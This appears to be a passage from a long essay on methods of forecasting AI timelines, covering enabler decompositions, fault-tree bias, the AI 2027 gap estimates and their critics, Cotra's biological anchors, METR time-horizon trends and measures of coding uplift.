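| Enablers | Median (years) | 90% chance (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Three in parallel | 11.4 | 24.3 |
| Three in parallel, and perhaps a similar fourth | 12.3 | 25.4 |
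| Three in parallel, and perhaps a much slower fourth | 15.9 | 47.5 |
| Three in parallel, correlated at 0.7 | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| Three in sequence | 19.3 | 38.4 |
| Three in sequence, and perhaps a similar fourth | 22.8 | 44.0 |

Correlation matters because the same things, such as funding or better computers, often speed up or delay several enablers at once. The table uses a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means the waits are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The median falls to about eight years, because if the first enabler arrives early, the others are likely to as well. With perfect correlation, all three arrive together and the median is five years.

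In sequence, perfect correlation lowers the median from 19.3 years to 15, but it delays the 90 per cent date from 38 years to 50 because a slow step no longer tends to be offset by a fast one. A fourth enabler also adds more delay in sequence than in parallel, since its wait can't overlap with the others.

### The fault tree experiment

Engineers use *fault trees*, which sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories, to estimate how likely it is to fail. In an experiment first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete.

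*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the branches removed and were warned that the categories shown probably didn't cover everything.

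Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Those who saw one of the shorter trees, which lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, should have put 46.8 per cent there. They only about doubled the original figure and spread the other 30 or so percentage points among the three remaining named branches. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

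Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree because they forget the ones they can't see, file them under a remaining branch, or trust the tree to be complete. The results pointed mainly to forgetting, since people judge how common something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

Any forecaster's list of enablers may be a shortened tree, but nobody knows which branches are missing. Cayley's list for powered flight in 1809 had one entry, the engine, because he thought he had already solved control. If forecasters behave like the students, they will make the entry for unknown enablers too small and be too confident that the named ones are the ones that matter.

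Forecasters will probably be overconfident about the named enablers too. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, it misses 20 to 50 per cent of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and none did.

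A second fault tree study gives a reason to distrust long lists as well. People who saw the full tree thought the car was more likely to fail overall than people who saw a shortened tree, though the car was the same.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for breaking an outcome into many required steps, assigning each a modest probability and multiplying them into a tiny one. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following year.

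Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but people tend to forget that condition. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start. If Silver had given Trump 50 per cent at the first stage and 80 per cent at each of the other five, the product would have been 16 per cent.

People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90 per cent, but a forecaster who won't go above 90 per cent for any single step will get at most 35 per cent.

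A list of required steps also leaves out other ways of reaching the goal. Casgevy, for example, treats sickle cell disease without the added gene that Orkin and Motulsky had thought necessary. An unforeseen substitute can change a forecast about as much as an unforeseen requirement. In the three-enabler example, a 50 per cent chance that one enabler has an unnamed substitute, just as hard to find, lowers the median from 11.4 years to about 10.4, which almost exactly cancels the effect of the unnamed fourth enabler. A forecaster who allows only for unknown obstacles is therefore biased towards late dates.

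A long list can be right despite the fallacy, because some capabilities do need many things at once. Bhabha's forecast for fusion failed because he allowed for too few. But forecasters who list dates can make a version of the same mistake by adding up waits that would overlap, or by allowing time for items that work on an earlier one would already have dealt with.

### Seven gaps to a superhuman coder

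The best-known decomposition in AI forecasting belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supplied the dates in *Timelines Forecast*, with help from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

The forecast was for the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company. The company must also be able to use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run thirty times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer.

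Lifland relied most on the "benchmarks and gaps" method. It starts with RE-Bench, a test made up of AI research tasks that skilled people work on for up to eight hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, created it. The forecasters first estimated when an AI would match the best human score. They then listed seven gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months of progress each would take at the 2024 pace.

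| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in a codebase of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
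| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this thirty times faster, and cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other task difficulty gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The gaps can be added because Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as the previous one plus a harder condition, so developers must reach them in order. The forecasters had to estimate only the extra difficulty of each condition, which is the kind of conditional judgement that Yudkowsky calls for in his critique.

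For example, to estimate the gap for feedback loops, Lifland first guessed that removing automatic scoring from RE-Bench would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this was only 5 to 50 per cent of the way to tasks that are hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by between 2 and 10. But he also thought an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have covered 50 to 90 per cent of the distance, so he kept only 10 to 50 per cent of the result. A chatbot combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. The reasoning is careful, but every number in it is a guess. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they had better data for the time horizon and for cost and speed than for the other gaps.

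Their simulation drew each gap from a range, with a correlation of 0.7 between gaps, on the grounds that if one is hard to close, the others probably are too. This was sensible, since treating the gaps as independent would have made the total look much more certain than it was. The simulation's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic, and January 2032 for FutureSearch.

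### The allowance for unknown unknowns

The last gap in the list, "other task difficulty gaps", covers what Lifland and Jurkovic called unknown unknowns. Lifland gave it 5.5 months (13 per cent of his total), Jurkovic 3 months (9 per cent) and FutureSearch 14.7 months (20 per cent). Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic explained his figure. The explanation under FutureSearch's figure is a copy of its paragraph on feedback loops, apparently pasted there by mistake.

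The fault tree experiment suggests checking these figures by imagining that the list had left out feedback loops, parallel projects and specialisation. To be consistent, Lifland would then have had to put 14.6 months under "other" instead of 5.5. Judging by the students and mechanics in the experiment, he would probably have added much less. He can't know whether his real list has omissions of that size.

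On Lifland's central figures, the 5.5-month entry for unknown gaps also delays the superhuman coder by only about three calendar months, because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up its own development. Lifland's central estimate was that superhuman coders would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress would reach (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times the 2024 pace. As the pace climbs towards that level, each month of the gap takes only about half a calendar month on average.

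His range for the unknown gaps was wide, with an 80 per cent chance that they would take between 1 and 30 months. But his lognormal distribution gives only about a 1 per cent chance that they would take more than ten years at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's range gives about 3 per cent. By comparison, someone who in 2025 thought that AI needed a successor to the transformer, and who trusted Lindy's law, would have given an even chance of waiting more than eight years for that successor alone.

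The entry for unknown gaps allows for forgotten engineering problems but hardly for a missing paradigm. This is easier to defend for a superhuman coder than for AGI, because a superhuman coder, by definition, only has to carry out experiments that people choose.

The forecasters also adjusted separately for events outside the model, such as government intervention or a war. This adjustment moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030 and FutureSearch's from January 2032 to November 2033. For Lifland, it had a much larger effect than the entry for unknown gaps.

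### Criticism, replies and revisions

FutureSearch accepted the method but estimated longer gaps, for reasons Schwarz (2025) explained on its behalf in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast*. The company's biggest disagreement was over feedback loops, which it expected to take 14 months longer than the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates. Developers train AI systems on signals such as human ratings and automatic tests, and many real projects have neither. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz found it hard to imagine developers taking much less time than that to build an AI that can do it, because people would need about that long to produce training examples or check the results.

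That is a strong argument if an AI has to practise on full-length tasks. Jurkovic thought it plausible that skills learned on easily checked tasks would carry over to other tasks. But Lifland admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. This fits Schwarz's view better.

The second-largest difference, ten months, was in the entry for unknown gaps. Schwarz's leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication between AI agents, which would have to agree on an approach, divide the work and combine their results. Once named, this problem could have its own entry. The 14.7 months for unknown gaps should then shrink if communication was most of what FutureSearch had in mind, but finding one omission is also a reason to suspect others.

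Another critic argued that forecasts of this kind have a bad record, because people are poor judges of what a task requires and keep discovering new gaps once the old ones close. Lifland replied that it had usually been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. He agreed that the history should worry forecasters, since some people once thought mastering chess would require general intelligence.

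If new gaps appear as old ones close, the allowance should grow with the length of the list. Suppose that each gap, once closed, has a chance *r* of revealing another of average length, which can reveal another in turn. The expected total is then

(sum of the named gaps) / (1 − r)

Lifland's named gaps add up to 37 months, so his 5.5 months for unknown gaps imply an *r* of about 0.13, or one new gap for every eight that close. Jurkovic's figures imply about one in eleven and FutureSearch's one in five. If the true rate were one in two, the unknown gaps would take as long as all the named ones together. Forecasters could check this rate against earlier lists of gaps, although they would have to decide what counts as a new gap.

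The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. Much of it concerned the forecasters' assumed curve for the time horizon. On the gaps, titotal mainly objected that the estimates are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody can validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had already noted that no benchmark could yet settle their predictions, though someone might create one.

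The critique also found that the starting point was based less on measurement than it appeared. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which pointed to a top score in 2026. Instead of this curve, the simulation used ranges that the forecasters had set by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but he and Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed that they should have made this clearer and that they could plausibly drop RE-Bench altogether.

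They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe the most important one, a programming error in how AI speeds up research, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program had algorithms improving 3.06 times as fast as they would without AI, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland had intended. Correcting this delayed the median by about nine months in the simpler of their two models, which extends the time horizon trend without listing gaps. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, moved that model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

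Lifland had already revised the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025, moving its median from December 2028 to March 2030. None of the changes he listed altered the size of a gap. The largest, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, accounted for eight months. So the biggest corrections came from the rule for turning gaps into calendar time rather than from gaps missing from the list. This is only weak evidence that the list was complete, because no AI had yet crossed the gaps when he made the changes.

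Lifland and Kokotajlo's broader defence was that nobody can avoid forecasting AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how long human lawyers will be in demand, and they argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal thought people shouldn't base such decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The two positions overlap, since Lifland and Kokotajlo also recommended robust plans, provided that these allow for AGI arriving soon.

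FutureSearch's use of the model is a better argument for decomposition. Its forecasters put their own numbers into the same code, and the comparison showed that feedback loops and the allowance for unknown gaps together explained more than half of their disagreement with Lifland over the gaps. Comparing only median years would not have shown this. The AI Futures Project replaced both models with a new one in December 2025.

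## Extrapolating a measured input to a threshold

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, ties AI progress to one quantity instead of listing gaps. That quantity is *effective compute*, the computation used to train an AI model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The AI Futures Model estimates when effective compute will be large enough. Kokotajlo had used the same method in retrospect to look for the year when engines matched bird muscle.

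The forecaster first chooses a measurable input that seems to drive the capability and works out how fast it is growing. The next step is to set the threshold, the level at which the capability should become possible. The last is to add a lag for turning enough of the input into something that works. If the input multiplies by *g* every year, the wait in years is

log(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ log(g) + lag

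Suppose the input must grow a thousandfold. That takes ten years if it doubles every year and three if it grows tenfold every year. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date slips by 3.3 years in the first case and one year in the second. At a given growth rate, an error of this size in the threshold shifts the date by the same number of years however long the wait is, while an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the wait in proportion to its length.

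The method assumes that everything else the capability needs will be ready by the time the input reaches the threshold. This was true of Fermi's pile, which by late 1942 only had to get bigger, but not of Hiram Maxim's flying machine, which had enough engine power in the 1890s but which he could not control.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind for AI is in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to estimate when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many readers have treated this as AGI. Her input was the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations, according to Scott Alexander's review of her report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

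Nobody knew how many operations transformative AI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The highest was the computation done by the brains of all animals over evolutionary history, which eventually produced the human brain. Between them were three estimates of the computation needed to train a network about as powerful as a human brain, depending on whether it had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Longer planning periods raise the threshold because each practice attempt uses more computation. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution.

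She also gave the anchors only 90 per cent of the total weight, leaving 10 per cent for the chance that the methods of 2020 would not work at any scale that anyone could afford, much as Lifland's last gap covered whatever his list had missed. She similarly separated steady gains in algorithmic efficiency from "breakthrough" progress that would make an impossible training run feasible.

Her median was in the early 2050s.

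### One wrong growth rate

Few people now expect AGI as late as the 2050s. To find out what went wrong, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the forecast's growth rates with data from 2020 to 2025. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounted for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But most of Crox's corrections apply to Cotra's version too.

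| Growth per year | Assumed | Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two assumed figures.) On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had largely foreseen the huge spending on data centres.

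Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match its performance with 44 times less computation, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She deliberately assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like AlexNet's but not at an AI that did not exist yet. The argument was sensible, but it led her to adjust the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve.

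Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve factors of ten. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would cover that distance by about 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year would cover it by about 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow.) By contrast, moving the threshold by a factor of a thousand changes the date by only three years at the faster rate. Alexander also found that the highest and lowest of the strange anchors, which drew much of the criticism, roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed the result.

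Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist mentioned that warning in passing, in a critique mostly about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for quantities like algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. His objection seems the most useful lesson, because a range wide enough to include threefold yearly gains would have given early dates far more weight. Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

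With Crox's growth rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. It is too early to count this as a success for the method, and agreement with other current forecasts is weak support because many of them extend the same trends. Cotra's own view has changed more than her model. In 2022 she shortened her median timeline to 2040. METR, where she now works, reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

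### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. By Alexander's account, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. A new paradigm would not show up as faster algorithmic progress, just as the invention of the aeroplane between 1900 and 1920 would not show up in the price of engines. Yudkowsky also argued that if the existing approach to AI would not work until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one before then.

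This second argument treats the two approaches as substitutes. If deep learning and a new paradigm each had an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching AGI by 2052, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 75 per cent. Cotra's 10 per cent allowed for the possibility that the known approach would not work, but a faster approach that nobody had found deserved weight too.

Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before the 2050s but for the wrong reason, because no new paradigm has appeared and models have kept improving roughly in line with effective compute. He counts one relevant surprise since 2020, the arrival in 2024 of *reasoning models*, LLMs that reason at length, but doesn't think they were the sort of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. Others reply that they were, since they gave developers a second way to improve results, by spending more computation on each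 answer. In his May essay on paradigms, Alexander himself listed them among the main discoveries behind today's LLMs. Whether they count as a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition, but they were an enabler that Cotra's model had not named.

### How a trend can contain missing enablers

Reasoning models barely affect Cotra's input, but they do affect a measure of what AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

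METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the experts took. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so an AI with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

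METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Alexander links the faster growth to reasoning models. An AI with a one-hour horizon needs 7.4 doublings to reach tasks that take a person a month, which would take 52 months at a seven-month doubling time and 30 at a four-month one.

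Someone extending the line in 2023 could not have named the discovery that was about to change its slope. But the line already reflected earlier discoveries that forecasters could not have named in 2019, such as training on human ratings. Anyone who extends such a trend assumes that researchers will keep finding enablers of similar size at a similar pace. A sceptic who names a missing enabler and adds the full wait for it to a trend-based date may be counting the delay twice, because the trend may already allow for it.

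Extrapolating a trend allows for future discoveries only if they keep coming and the measure can detect them. In fusion, the record triple product stopped rising after 1995. The triple product also doesn't measure tritium breeding, and METR's trend can't reflect an ability that its tasks don't require.

### Where the time-horizon measure strains

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under about 40 hours. She abandoned that forecast in early March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The record had been about five hours in January, and METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Cotra then expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

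METR had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon can require unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AIs, though elsewhere the usual assumption is close to right. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.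 A forecaster who fits one straight line through both ranges may mistake rapid growth in the horizon over the easier range for rapid progress in capability.

Cotra doubts that the threshold needs to be anywhere near a year, because most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones. Few people could share the work of fixing one bug, but a team can divide a month's work on a website. If AIs could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, teams of them might be able to handle projects of any size, with some AIs assigning work to others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But if it mostly works, the threshold could be several doublings of task length closer than it looks.

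### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model relied heavily on this graph at first. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The model forecasts when the *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

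AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required horizon, measured at 80 per cent success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

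By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead wanted other measures. The AI Futures Project explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and it added two ways of setting the threshold.

Its preferred measure is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI does not help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and a threshold uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecast depends much more on the starting point than on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds only about four months.

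| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to reach 20 | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Measurements of uplift span this whole range. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, which may well be too high. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, used LLMs to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex software would have taken an engineer working without AI. By these estimates, 8 per cent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates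 as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less.

The third measure is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. It had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. They give this measure less weight than uplift because revenue also depends on other factors, such as how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

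Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results, which gives some protection against bias. But he chose all of them himself, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. An enabler missing from the model would also delay all three dates at once, so their agreement is not evidence that the model includes every enabler.

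The forecasters used their judgement to allow for that. The model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Halstead lowered this to 60, partly to account for unknown unknowns. Lifland added some time in case a shortage of training data slowed progress. He noted that a date he had adjusted in a similar way in 2025 now looked better than the unadjusted model output. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. In November the Project moved the dates earlier again.

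### Task lengths inside AI companies

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's work. Its tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow, and a program can usually check the result. Real work depends on knowing the project and the people, and METR has found that AI agents do much worse when people judge all of their work than when automatic tests score it.

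AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their agents do with real work. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier estimated how long each job that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the frequent interventions only because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

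OpenAI published a second report under the same title on 18 November. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, so a single average horizon hides large differences between kinds of task.

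Google's safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the companies' figures with benchmark results. He estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from their ECI scores, and got 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for the best model available on 1 September. The central figures for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark estimate was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. When he compared each company's internal figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than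 the METR trend would predict.

The gap is real, but its size depends on the choice of 80 per cent as the required success rate. Some of the jobs that researchers hand over are probably impossible as stated, an objection Naam addresses in his essay. If 15 per cent are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If 20 per cent are impossible, it has to succeed on all the others. METR's suite mostly avoids this problem because its task times come from people who finished the tasks. The internal record looks better at 50 per cent. A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of roughly two to three hours. That is still less than an eighth of Naam's benchmark figure, even though his figure is for the stricter 80 per cent test.

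Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic has published less about its internal work than OpenAI has, and it required METR to remove the most persuasive evidence from its November report.

METR has been trying to narrow the gap by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, but the models were weaker on work that needed judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

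For a threshold forecast, the unevenness of automation across tasks matters more than the average. OpenAI pointed out in September that as agents take over more research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of the researchers' time and become bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output.

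## What AI has been said to lack

Critics have said that AI lacks several abilities, including high-level planning. Those who conclude that AGI is therefore far off are forecasting that AGI needs the missing ability and that nobody will supply it soon. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Kokotajlo's two-part test

Kokotajlo's comparison of planes with birds was partly a reply to this kind of argument. People who make it usually claim that the human brain has some important property, that nobody knows how to build it into AI, and that evolution took ages to produce it, so powerful AI must be a long way off. Kokotajlo answered that people could list such properties even if powerful AI were close, because evolution produces intricate and efficient designs whether or not a cruder design would work. Birds use far less energy than planes and can take off from rough ground,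 but planes flew without matching them in either respect.

A missing property therefore implies a long wait only if AI needs it and developers won't work it out soon after they have the main inputs. Kokotajlo took these inputs to be the size of the network and the length of its training. He expected them to help developers find whatever was missing, because developers can use computing power to search for designs and a bigger network makes a workable design easier to find.

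Kokotajlo used *data efficiency*, the ability to learn from few examples, to show what a good argument would look like. In this argument, an AI that ran a company but learned more slowly than people would make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had them. It also claimed that researchers had tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people, and that bigger networks need fewer examples but, on the existing trend, would still learn less efficiently than people after growing by several factors of ten. Kokotajlo made up these supporting claims to be plausible and did not check them. He was not convinced by the argument, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as well that flight control would hold up the aeroplane.

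In that example, control was necessary, and it arrived about nine years after Hiram Maxim had enough engine power to leave the ground. Nine years counts as "soon" for someone who wants to know the decade, but not for someone choosing between 2028 and 2035, so the test works only if the critic gives a date.

### Multi-step reasoning

Developers have largely supplied multi-step reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in stages. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a test of it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links them. Five years later, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles. In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because excitement about LLMs had drawn effort away from other ideas. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model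 o3 scored 87.5 per cent when given very large amounts of computing power.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one in September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

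In both cases developers kept the LLM and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. Reasoning was probably necessary, as the critics thought, but they were wrong about how long it would take to achieve.

### Planning and long chains of steps

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI still lacked abilities such as reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, and could not yet invent its own scientific hypotheses. Even so, he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Hierarchical planning means breaking a distant goal into smaller goals and those into steps, and researchers have published on it since at least the early 1990s.

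For software, developers mostly got round the planning problem by making each step more reliable. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right has a 90 per cent chance. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that this kind of improvement best explains why coding agents suddenly became useful at the end of 2025. He had seen no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy expected that making agents work would take another decade. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession.

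AI agents still do badly when nobody has set out the task for them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put one in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. The café's AI, Mona, hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also missed order deadlines, which left the café with no coffee or food on some days, and it bought 120 eggs though the kitchen could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop lost $30,000 in three months, mostly to rent, and its AI did almost no long-term strategic planning.

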